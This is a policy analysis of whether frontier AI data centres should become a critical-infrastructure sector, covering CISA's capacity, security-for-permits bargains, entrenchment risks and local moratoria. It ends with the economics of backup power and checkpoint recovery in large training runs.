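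A power that belongs to one official also depends on who holds the post. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since President Trump returned to office. Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that in early November Andersen was approaching the legal limit on his time as acting director and the White House had named no nominee. Officials were considering a change of title that would let him stay. A company that Andersen brought into a sector could not be sure that his successor would want it there.

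### Whether CISA could run another sector

Montgomery's testimony also gives the fullest account of how little CISA could offer its existing sectors in the spring of 2026. By the agency's own assessment, 40 per cent of the posts in key mission areas were vacant. The President's budget for 2027 proposed cutting its funding by a further $707 million, to a little over $2 billion. It would halve spending on risk management and cut spending on work with companies and other outside partners by $58 million, or 65 per cent. Congress had resisted similar cuts the year before, so the administration might not get the cuts it wanted.

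The division that deals with outside partners had already lost as much as 95 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to press reports that Montgomery cites. Algeier's experience suggests that some of its work survived. His centre held calls with the division at least once a month and found it responsive, until the shutdown ended the calls. But the coordinating councils, a more formal arrangement, had not met their lead agencies for over a year when he testified.

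The planning was out of date too. The government last completed its national plan for protecting infrastructure in 2013. It promised a new one for 2025 but missed the deadline. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, when the largest AI clusters were a tiny fraction of their present size. In September 2025, CISA gave a newer version to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. CISA does not seem to have published that version, so owners are unlikely to follow it.

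These problems seem to have begun before the cuts. In 2021 the GAO reported that CISA had never assessed whether its support for communications companies worked, and the GAO's recommendation to do so was still open in April 2026. In 2023 the GAO found that lead agencies lacked the money to carry out their duties. It has made 106 public recommendations on federal and infrastructure cybersecurity since 2010, and dozens are still open.

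CISA also had little spare expertise in AI. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to play its normal role in helping to develop a response to AI-driven hacking. In September, Andersen said that CISA wanted to hire people with broad knowledge of infrastructure rather than sector specialists. He needed staff who could change tasks from day to day (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). A new AI sector would need the kind of specialists that CISA was choosing not to recruit.

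These numbers are a strong reason not to expect much from designation soon, but a weaker reason to reject it. Despite them, Montgomery asks Congress to create and fund a critical-infrastructure sector for space. CISA has also begun hiring again since he spoke, so it might be better staffed to support a sector created in 2027 than it was in April 2026.

Staff shortages also affect the narrower tools. Putting a company on a list takes little expertise, but Andersen's method requires officials to understand a company's operations well enough to discuss individual assets. For a frontier cluster, that means knowing about chips, networks, cooling and the services running on top of them. Algeier proposes a less demanding arrangement, in which CISA assigns an analyst to cover information technology, communications and space together. That analyst could get to know the companies, but could hardly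 examine a half-million-chip site in the detail Andersen wants.

A similar problem arose when the government tried to study AI without creating a new sector. It required each lead agency to assess the risks that AI posed to its own industry, but GAO found gaps in the department's guidance, including on how to identify the risks and judge how serious they were. The department agreed to fill the gaps. These assessments are still a sensible alternative to an AI sector, because a hospital regulator or an energy department knows more than an AI company about what happens when a tool fails. But they will be of little use until the agencies have a sound way to carry them out.

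### The precedents of space and the bioeconomy

Advocates have sought a critical-infrastructure sector for space systems for years, and CISA agreed that there should be one in a 2021 report that Congress had ordered on the sector list. The bioeconomy, which covers industries that use living things to make products such as medicines and materials, was another candidate at the time. Neither became a sector, and the White House kept the number at 16 when it rewrote its policy in 2024. The new policy also left out the cloud computing sector that others had wanted. This is perhaps the closest parallel, since most frontier clusters have cloud companies as owners or tenants.

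Evidence of dependence was not enough to make space a critical-infrastructure sector, though space had at least as good a claim as AI does now. Power grids and banks take their timing from satellites, ships and aircraft navigate by them, and farmers use their images. Visner described how, a day before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack on a commercial satellite network also disrupted electrical power in Germany. Nobody has yet documented a comparable chain of failures starting at a frontier cluster.

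According to Hayden, space was not designated a critical-infrastructure sector because it was difficult to get everyone in government to accept one agency as the lead. Several agencies already deal with space, including NASA, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Critics also object that space overlaps with too many other sectors. Both problems would arise with AI, whose chips, power, fibre and customers fall under different departments.

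ARI replies that AI is different because it has no regulator of its own. Satellite operators need licences for the frequencies they use, and biotechnology companies need approval for new medicines and engineered crops. A new sector for either industry would duplicate some of this supervision, while an AI sector would begin to fill a gap. Montgomery's testimony supports part of this argument, because he wants a space sector but would not give NASA regulatory powers, since rules for space systems already exist.

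Officials might treat AI differently for this reason, but it doesn't follow that sector status would help. A lead agency would still need a statute to make a developer protect its model weights, and Congress could pass one without adding a sector. Designation might make such a law easier to write by establishing who is responsible, but supporters would have to put political effort into the designation first.

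The space industry also shows how much companies can do while they wait for a place on the sector list. Companies founded its information-sharing centre in 2019, and it now has over 120 members and a watch centre in Colorado that monitors threats. AI companies can already join the information technology sector's sharing centre, which takes no government money. In February, Andersen discussed plans for a separate AI centre, CyberScoop reported. These centres depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from some legal risks when they share warnings, and Algeier and Mayer asked Congress to renew it for the long term. That renewal may help cluster operators more than a place on the sector list would.

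### Security in exchange for land and power

Voluntary sharing does not pay for expensive defences. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to fund them in the third part of its series *Compute in America*. IFP notes that AI developers are racing one another. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers could fall behind rivals that spent less, so each company protects its models less than would be best for the country. Most companies also lack the expertise to stop such attackers without help from the intelligence agencies.

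IFP would offer companies help they badly want in exchange for security commitments. In "Special Compute Zones", the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and the companies would commit to protecting important AI technology from foreign adversaries. The zones could use federal land, or sites with nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, where much of the electrical equipment is already in place. Training suits this plan because it can go wherever there is power, unlike services that need to be near their users.

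The offer is attractive because delay is expensive. IFP estimated that building a data centre around the Nvidia H100, then a common AI chip, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity added only about $560 a year, or 5 per cent. A developer would therefore gain little from cheaper power but a great deal from getting power sooner. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold its output beyond 2030. A company facing such waits might accept strict security rules for a site that could open years earlier.

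In January 2025, President Biden had already tried a version of this bargain with Executive Order 14141, which tied the use of federal land to security proposals. IFP supported the idea but criticized the order for lacking a full plan for faster permits, requiring clean energy when gas was the quickest option, and setting security requirements too weak to stop a determined state. The first two faults made the offer less attractive, and the third meant the government asked too little in return.

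President Trump revoked the order before anyone could learn whether the bargain worked. One disadvantage of relying on an executive order is that the next president can withdraw its terms, whereas a signed lease is harder to undo. The government could also undercut the bargain by offering quick permits without conditions, since companies would then have no reason to accept security rules in return.

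Even a well-designed bargain would bind only the companies that accepted it. The table shows who IFP's scheme would probably cover and who could avoid it.

| Site or company | Likely position under Special Compute Zones |
|---|---|
| New training cluster of 5 gigawatts or more inside a zone | Bound by the security commitments |
| Existing clusters | Outside, because they already have their land and permits |
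| New cluster below 5 gigawatts | Outside, however valuable its models |
| Cluster on private land with its own generators | Outside, unless the owner wants federal help |
| Developer renting computing power inside a zone | Bound only if the agreement covers tenants |

IFP's 5-gigawatt minimum, chosen with future training sites in mind, would exclude every cluster running today. Colossus 2, the largest, has less than a fifth of that capacity, and xAI has shown by installing its own turbines that a company can build at great scale without waiting for the grid. To protect existing models, officials would have to set the minimum far lower or offer current operators something else, such as government contracts, which Lee also recommends.

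An agreement that protected only the training site would also leave weights exposed, because developers copy finished models to the sites that serve customers, and a thief needs only one copy. IFP wants the commitments to come from the leading AI and computing firms, so the government could write them to cover every site where a company keeps its most valuable weights. The government could also name the security standard, such as one of RAND's five security levels, and send inspectors to check compliance.

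Once a company has its permit and has built the cluster, the government has less to withhold, but the company's duty to protect the site lasts for as long as the cluster runs. The government would keep more control if it owned the land and the lease let it fine or remove a tenant with poor security than if it had only approved a power line.

Companies that avoid the bargain would still face the investment reviews and export controls that WilmerHale describes, which help keep foreign adversaries from gaining access through ownership or trade. But an American company that owns its site and guards its weights poorly could comply with all these rules.

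### A strategy before a designation

A more modest proposal before Congress, H.R. 8711, the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, would require a strategy for defending data centres against outside attackers and protecting the communities around them. The two-section bill's stated purpose covers data centres in general and does not mention AI or a new sector. Montgomery made a similar request in writing a week before the bill was introduced. Both proposals would make officials study the problem before Congress decided on a remedy. Most other proposals concentrate on the companies and their customers, but the bill also covers surrounding communities.

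A strategy could settle some practical matters, such as which agency responds when an operator reports a drone over its cooling plant. It would not by itself pay for guards or require anyone to hire them. The government's discouraging record with the national infrastructure plan also shows that a legal deadline does not guarantee that a document will appear.

The bill has made little visible progress. Its sponsors introduced it on 7 May 2026, and it went the same day to the Homeland Security Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. A month later, Congress Docket's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) listed no further action. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy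 Roundup*, found that incoming committee leaders were promising to investigate AI companies and data centres, while some lobbied against a special AI panel that might take work from their own committees.

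## The case against protected status

The other main objection is that designation could protect the lead of the companies behind frontier clusters, which are already among the richest in the world, and give them new grounds for resisting public control. Small companies might be unable to afford the required security, while designated companies could get permits and power more easily and expect to be rescued if they failed. Designated companies could also operate with more secrecy while staying in close contact with officials.

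### Who makes the argument

Competition scholars supply much of the evidence against protected status, but not all of them oppose it. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate cloud computing and use that position against customers and rivals. Yet Ramzanali, who directs technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends making the cloud its own critical-infrastructure sector. He expects this to bring better threat intelligence, federal tracking of important data centres, and power to allocate cloud capacity for defence. He would combine designation with strict limits on the companies' market power.

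Opponents of local data-centre projects are more hostile to the companies, but their objection is to the construction. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, calls the building programme a corporate power grab that lets the largest technology companies consolidate control over the economy. Local Progress adapted the guide from a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised those companies.

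Critics from the other political direction object to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, argued in 2023 that some heads of AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from start-up competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How to Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* argues more mildly that rules should keep costs low so that more companies can compete.

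The claim that designation would entrench the largest operators is an inference from these critics' work, which does not address critical-infrastructure status for frontier clusters. Most of the evidence for the claim has to come from other industries, especially banking.

### Cloud and frontier compute

Ramzanali puts Amazon's share of worldwide cloud revenue at 31 per cent, Microsoft's at 24 and Alphabet's at 11. He dates the figures to late 2024, but the release he cites came out in February 2024, so they are probably from late 2023. His later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, gives 29, 20 and 13 per cent. On either count, the three companies have over 60 per cent of the market. The three largest American airlines have a similar share of their market, while the three largest banks hold only 35 per cent of bank assets.

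Cloud revenue includes storage, databases and other services unrelated to frontier models. According to Ramzanali, the same three companies operate about six in ten AI data centres worldwide. That figure is closer to a share of frontier compute, but it is based on the number of sites, so a small one counts as much as Colossus 2. Calculating the share of frontier compute would require counting chips and deciding whether to attribute them to the owner of the building, the cloud company or the developer that uses them.

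Some companies at the frontier are not among the largest cloud providers. xAI built Colossus 2 for itself, and Oracle runs the machines at Abilene. But several of the newer companies depend on the older ones. By 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and at least $2 billion from Alphabet. Counting companies would therefore overstate the number of independent competitors.

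### What security rules cost

Much of the cost of complying with a security rule is fixed. A company needs an incident team, background checks and an auditor whether it has one site or forty. A large company spreads that cost over more customers, while a small one has to raise prices, leave the market, or rent from a rival that already complies.

In banking, a designated critical-infrastructure sector, compliance takes up a larger share of expenses at small banks than at larger ones. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance made up about 8.7 per cent of non-interest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 per cent at banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion. Those costs came from banking law as a whole, though, and neither security rules nor the sector's critical-infrastructure status explains most of them.

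The pattern may not hold for companies that build frontier clusters, because none of them is small. At the $45,000 per chip that IFP estimated for an earlier generation, a cluster of half a million chips would cost over $22 billion. The American Security Project proposes defence spending equal to about 0.4 per cent of what it wants invested in computing capacity. Defences that could stop a determined state might cost several times more, but the price of chips and electricity would still matter far more to a company deciding whether to enter the market.

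The danger is greater for companies that do not build clusters. ARI's definition of the AI sector would include a start-up with a dozen employees. Binding security standards for the whole sector could cost such a company a large part of its budget, even though an attack on it would barely affect the country.

Regulators know how to spare smaller operators these fixed costs. The grid's cybersecurity standards sort equipment by its potential impact, and a power plant generally leaves the lowest tier only if it can produce at least 1,500 megawatts. CISA's draft reporting rules would also exempt most small businesses. Fixed costs are therefore a good argument against using ARI's broad definition in binding rules, but a weak one against rules for the biggest clusters.

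### Faster permits for the largest sites

The second mechanism starts with the scarcity of permits and electricity. If a few companies get them sooner, they can build sooner, earn more and outbid competitors for the next site. The federal government already offers some of this help without a critical-infrastructure designation. The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, 2025) directs agencies to help "Qualifying Projects."

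To qualify, a project must be either a "Data Center Project", defined as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, or supporting infrastructure such as power lines and chip factories. The company must also commit at least $500 million, add more than 100 megawatts of load, show that the project protects national security, or persuade one of four cabinet secretaries to select it. A new AI site above 100 megawatts therefore qualifies on size alone, while a 60-megawatt site cannot qualify, however important it is to national security.

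| Area | What the order directs agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Finance | Offer support that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Environmental review | Find or create exemptions for projects that normally have little effect, and presume that federal aid below half a project's cost does not trigger a review |
| Permits | Put projects on a federal tracking system with faster schedules, and revise rules on air, water and contaminated land |
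| Wildlife and water | Consult once on ten years of common construction work, and consider a nationwide permit for work affecting waterways |
| Land | Offer federal sites, including polluted ones suitable for reuse, and lease land on military bases |

The last item may explain a mistaken claim that the order made data centres military installations. It directs the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable sites on existing bases and lease them competitively, so a data centre built under such a lease would stand on a base. The order does not change the legal status of any other data centre, and it never uses the term "critical infrastructure".

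The order supports part of the entrenchment argument. It reserves federal help for projects that only well-financed companies can build and, unlike the Biden order it replaced, requires no general security commitments in return. However, this help would remain even if critics defeated designation entirely, and Congress could designate frontier clusters without giving them any advantage in permits.

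Designation could make new privileges easier to justify. The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, a House bill, would let private owners of critical infrastructure hold anti-drone weapons, and data-centre companies could be among them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The purpose is reasonable after the attacks in the Gulf, but the bill shows how a separate law can attach new powers to the designation.

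Priority for electricity would be harder to defend, because other customers would lose power as a direct result. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities cut power to some natural gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Registration made sense for those facilities because the grid needed their gas. A frontier cluster the size of Colossus 2 uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes, and keeping it running in a shortage would mean cutting that much power elsewhere. An operator might justify that to keep a hospital's model running, but not to continue a training run that can restart from a checkpoint.

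### Local refusals in 2026

Federal help does not guarantee that a town will accept a data centre, and in 2026 many towns refused. In *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, the law firm McGuireWoods counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August and more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions. It put the value of blocked or delayed projects at an estimated $64 billion.

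New York went furthest. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium in the US, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. In May she had ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". The decision may have been easier in New York than elsewhere because the state had few large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*), but developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new load to its grid.

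A Siena University poll in August found that voters supported the data centre pause by two to one, and a month later 63 per cent said they would not want a data centre near their part of the state once the pause ended. But only 2 per cent of likely voters in a later Quinnipiac poll called the issue the most important one in the governor's race. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports all three results. Nationally, one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction and most opposed a data centre in their own community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*.

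The Legislature had approved a stricter bill in June, with a one-year halt on new permits for sites above 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it and had until the end of the year to decide (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred her order to the bill. A pause applies only to new sites, so it could also protect companies that already have sites from competitors that don't.

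Local governments do not always oppose data centres. When Oregon's governor paused permits, the town of Umatilla declared a state of emergency because it feared losing millions in tax revenue. More than 20 data-centre projects are running or under way there, about a fifth of the state's total, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Liu (2026) argues in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. If so, leaving every decision to towns would help the large companies that Local Progress wants towns to stop. Massachusetts has tried to strengthen towns' position by requiring developers to agree on local benefits before they seek state approval.

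Promoters often respond to local refusals by describing data centres as infrastructure and a matter of national security. A draft policy statement from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for conservative state legislators, treats data centres as foundational infrastructure comparable to roads and broadband, according to Independent Women's *Our Sputnik Moment* (2026). The advocacy group Power the Future has asked Congress to investigate opponents of what it calls one of the most important "national-security buildouts" of the President's term (Fox News). In October, OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank formed a lobbying group whose first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centres, according to Cawley's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (2026).

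This language is close to that of a critical-infrastructure regime, but the legal tool under discussion is federal pre-emption, in which Congress or an agency sets a rule that displaces state and local law. Experts quoted by Bloomberg Law cited earlier fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents (Bracewell, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* that an AT&T executive at an industry event in November praised the certainty developers would gain from federal permitting rules that override conflicting state ones. In May 2025 the House passed a broader measure, a moratorium on state and local AI laws that would have blocked limits on data centres, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, but it never became law.

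No clear example has surfaced of an official using critical-infrastructure status to override a local refusal, and American sector status carries no power to do so. The status could still help a lobbyist who wants Congress to create that power. Opponents of federal pre-emption are trying to rule it out. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to stop the President from using emergency powers to displace zoning and permitting rules for data centres. Barrett (2026) proposes banning federal pre-emption of siting decisions outside federal land in the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*. A similar ban in a designation statute would answer most of this objection.

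### The expectation of rescue

Once a government calls a company indispensable, lenders may conclude that the government will not let it fail. They then charge the company less interest, so it can borrow more, take greater risks and outgrow competitors that lack this advantage. Clusters are expensive enough that small differences in interest rates matter. On $22 billion of debt, a rate half a percentage point lower saves $110 million a year.

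Banking offers a direct test, because regulators publish a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. In *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) found that the stricter rules for listed banks lowered their market value, but that being officially named partly offset the loss, as one would expect if investors read it as a promise of support. For AI, it matters both that naming seems to have had some value of its own and that the duties cost these banks more than they gained from being named.

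Governments also rescue customers of companies they never designated as critical. In March 2023, American regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared that its failure would spread to other banks. The bank had been too small to fall under the strictest rules. If hospitals and the armed forces came to depend on one AI company, officials would face similar pressure to rescue its customers, whether or not they had designated the company as critical.

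A cluster can also keep running after its operator goes bankrupt, because the chips and cooling plant would still work and a court or a buyer could continue to operate them. Officials could require operators to plan how a successor would take over the machines, staff and contracts, much as bank regulators require plans for winding up large banks. The government could then promise to protect the service and still let shareholders lose their money. Protecting the service without protecting shareholders would be harder under a regime that designates companies, as ARI's list of important entities would, than under one that designates services or sites.

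### Secrecy and access to officials

Critical-infrastructure programmes depend on companies admitting weaknesses, which few will do in public. Since 2002, federal law has therefore exempted security information from public-records requests when companies voluntarily give it to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials have also met companies in closed councils. Critics infer that operators could use the exemption to hide facts the public needs, and the councils to shape rules in meetings that residents and smaller competitors cannot attend.

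Officials already disagree about how much data centres should disclose. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, one of the fastest-growing regions for AI data centres, told state regulators to penalise sites that failed to disclose their water use. In November a Commerce Department adviser suggested that states should ease reporting requirements for developers that invest in local communities. A drawing of a cooling system can interest both a saboteur and a resident worried about a well, so an operator could sincerely claim that a request from either endangers security.

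The 2002 law is narrower than this worry suggests, since it does not stop an agency from demanding the same facts under its own powers. Texas could still require water figures from a designated cluster. The risk is that new laws could extend the secrecy to whole sites or to all of an operator's dealings with government. Congress could reduce that risk by listing what must stay public, such as total water and electricity use, emissions and subsidies, none of which would help an attacker much.

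The industry's access to officials is harder to blame on designation. More than 200 companies, associations and groups, including supporters and opponents of the industry, lobbied on data-centre issues between April and June 2026, over twice as many as a year earlier, according to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*. They did so even though AI data centres had no critical-infrastructure sector of their own. Companies in the existing sectors, meanwhile, had lost their regular council meetings with officials, so hiring a lobbyist would be a better way for an AI company to influence Washington than waiting for a council seat.

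### The cloud as a utility

Ramzanali would address concentration by treating the cloud more like a railway or a telephone network. In 1887 Congress required railways to charge reasonable prices and stop discriminating between customers, and in 1906 it barred them from carrying coal from mines they owned. Ramzanali would impose similar rules on cloud companies, with critical-infrastructure status as part of the same law.

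Under his first rule, structural separation, a company that rents out computing power could not also own AI models or applications that depend on it. Google, for example, would have to split its cloud business from its Gemini models. His second rule, neutrality, would require cloud companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. The Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had given a major AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips. Finally, customers could move their data to a competitor without paying the fees that now discourage them.

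These rules would only partly cover frontier clusters. Ramzanali excludes private clouds, meaning computers a company runs for its own use, and acknowledges that Meta could therefore still build data centres for its own models. By the same logic, the rules would not apply to xAI when it trains its own models on Colossus 2. They would do more for a developer that rents computing power, such as one competing with OpenAI for Oracle's chips. A later paper by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan proposes a similar neutrality rule for AI companies, because many start-ups depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

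The separation rule could also slow technical work or raise prices, because a company that owns both the cloud and the model can design its chips, network and software together. Ramzanali replies that a split might even benefit shareholders, since some customers now avoid buying computing power from a competitor. That is possible, but investors' estimates of what Amazon's cloud business would be worth alone are weak evidence of how well separate companies would run a frontier cluster.

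### Duties on the largest sites

Supporters of designation can best answer the entrenchment argument by saying that if duties apply only to the largest sites, incumbents pay for them and smaller competitors do not. Two financial companies have treated this kind of status as a burden, apparently because they thought the prestige was not worth the supervision. In 2014 American regulators named the insurer MetLife systemically important, which would have brought stricter federal supervision. MetLife sued, and a court overturned the decision in 2016. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold much of its business and persuaded regulators to drop its designation the same year.

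Three design choices would make the answer hold for AI. The first is a size threshold that exempts small developers from binding duties. Ramzanali rejects such a threshold for cloud companies because he sees no meaningful small businesses in that market and thinks new entrants should meet the same standards. His reasoning is weaker for AI as a whole, where many small companies build on rented machines. Even a high threshold would still bind some new entrants, such as xAI, which was founded in 2023 and now runs the largest site.

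The second choice is to impose duties without privileges. Executive Order 14318 does roughly the opposite, since it offers benefits to data centers starting at 100 megawatts and requires little in exchange. A designation law could require security, incident reports and continuity plans while stating that designation brings no priority for permits or power and no promise of financial support. IFP's Special Compute Zones would grant privileges in exchange for security, so they would need other safeguards against entrenchment.

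The third is an obligation to give competitors fair access. Security duties alone would make a large cluster safer, but they would not make it easier for a start-up to rent part of it, and an operator might cite security to turn customers away. An access rule would let the operator refuse a customer for a specific, documented risk, and let a regulator check whether the operator applied the same test to its own partners.

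All three choices would need legislation to be dependable, whereas the President can designate a sector without Congress. The support could therefore arrive years before the duties and the access rules, and companies that had already received it would have little reason to help Congress enact them.

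## What is lost when a cluster stops

A continuity duty for frontier clusters makes sense only if a stoppage harms people outside the company. Operators' building plans offer some early evidence on this, because several operators have deliberately given training sites less protection than sites that serve customers.

### Backup power at training sites

A conventional data centre has two separate power supplies, as well as batteries that run the computers for a few minutes if the grid fails and diesel generators that then take over. Cloud companies add a second layer of protection by grouping several data centres into a region, so a customer can run the same program in more than one building. Both layers cost money and take time to build, and companies racing to train models are short of time.

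At its Atlanta site, Microsoft did without generators, batteries and the usual duplicate power connections to the AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the site can achieve 99.99 per cent availability for the price of 99.9 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, the site would be without power for about 53 minutes a year, compared with nearly nine hours at 99.9 per cent. If the local grid is that reliable, generators would save very little computing time.

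To add AI capacity quickly, Meta put up halls of metal and stretched membrane, and each hall gets all its power through one set of switchgear, according to Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025). The halls at its Prometheus cluster in Ohio have no backup diesel generators, which Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls a trade of redundancy for speed. Meta has had to shut down one data centre after an excavator damaged a power pole. If a campus had enough power for only two of its three buildings, Meta would switch off the membrane hall first, because the older buildings host many services that it has committed to keep running.

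However, officials could mistake a hall for expendable if they considered only what it computes. Meta's halls contain network switches that connect them to the other buildings in the region, and in some regions one hall holds about a quarter of the computing capacity. Meta's engineers warn that if they put too many core services in such a hall, its failure could bring down the whole region and then stop training across a group of regions.

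The Uptime Institute, which advises on and certifies data-centre reliability, doubts that most builders will copy these designs. AI chips cost far more than the equipment that powers them, so idle time is expensive. The institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) gives the example of Applied Digital, which lost more than $60 million in production in early 2024 when prolonged outages hit a cryptocurrency site without redundant power. Builders also cannot predict what work a site will do in several years, and customers who run services on it will want guarantees.

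A rough calculation for the Abilene campus shows why companies reach different answers about backup power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the campus's capital cost at $31.2 billion. Spread over four years, that is about $21 million a day, whether or not the chips are working. The Uptime Institute says backup power for campuses above 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install. Abilene has 824 megawatts of computing equipment, so full backup might cost several hundred million. At $300 million, backup would have to prevent 14 idle days over the four years to pay for itself. It could do so if the power supply were unreliable, but never on a grid as good as the one Microsoft describes.

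In its first winter, the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Generators would have helped with the power problems but not with frozen or broken cooling equipment. Sites that make their own electricity may have more such trouble. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on on-site power, and describes a small off-grid site in Virginia whose gas turbines failed for 24 hours. The site kept running on diesel, and neighbours complained of burning lungs.

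Customers seem to rank the two kinds of work as Meta does. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarises a discussion among data-centre managers from ten organisations, who agreed that resilience becomes more critical once a model serves customers. The managers came from industries such as finance and healthcare, not from frontier developers. They also thought that training might need more resilience as companies retrain their models more often.

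### How a training run survives a failure

Operators can tolerate a weaker power supply partly because they already have to make training survive constant small failures. In the standard method, recovery works like this:

1. At a set interval, the chips save a checkpoint. Each writes out its share of the weights, along with running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight.
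2. A component fails, and the whole job stalls.
3. Monitoring software identifies the faulty machine and replaces it with a spare.
4. The chips re-establish their network connections, which takes longer as the cluster grows.
5. Each chip loads its share of the last checkpoint.
6. The chips redo the work lost since that checkpoint, then carry on.

The operator has to choose how often to save a checkpoint. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be redone after a failure. Let δ be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving then takes about δ/T of the running time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, so redoing lost work takes about T/(2M) of the running time.

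*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the total time lost is smallest when the time spent saving checkpoints equals the expected time spent redoing work after failures. If δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints and M is the mean time between failures, setting δ/T equal to T/(2M) gives T = √(2δM), the Young–Daly rule.

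Meta's training of Llama 3, a large run by the standards of 2024, used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The average time between interruptions, M, was therefore about 186 minutes. If saving held up the run for one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving would take one minute in every 19, or about 5 per cent of the time, and redoing lost work would take another 5 per cent, for a total overhead of about 10 per cent.

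Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training, despite restarts and planned maintenance, so each save probably held up the run for less than a minute. If that pause (δ) is ten seconds, the rule gives an interval of about eight minutes between saves and an overhead of about 4 per cent. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions.

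If the whole site loses power for three days, the developer loses those three days, at most 19 minutes of earlier work, and the time it takes to restart the cooling and check the machines. The developer and its investors pay for the idle chips. The new model arrives about three days late, and customers keep using the old one in the meantime. Developers have chosen to pause training for longer than this. The loss would be hard to call "debilitating", the word used in the American legal definition of critical infrastructure.

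### Larger runs and several sites

Clusters have grown since Llama 3, and the time between failures shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for 100,000 chips whose network links each fail once in five years on average. The first failure would probably come within half an hour, since five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's experience at this scale. A recurring job on about 32,000 chips achieved 95 to 97 per cent effective training time, better than Llama 3 achieved on half as many. With the standard method on 100,000 chips, however, Meta's engineers estimated a failure every 18 minutes, and each recovery took up to 10 minutes. That left as little as 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent, for training. The Young–Daly rule does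 not apply here, because it holds only when saving and recovery take much less time than the gap between failures (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013).

Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group copies the model's current state from the healthy groups and rejoins them. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. The engineers found no significant loss of quality in the finished model, but extrapolated this from experiments on only 256 chips.

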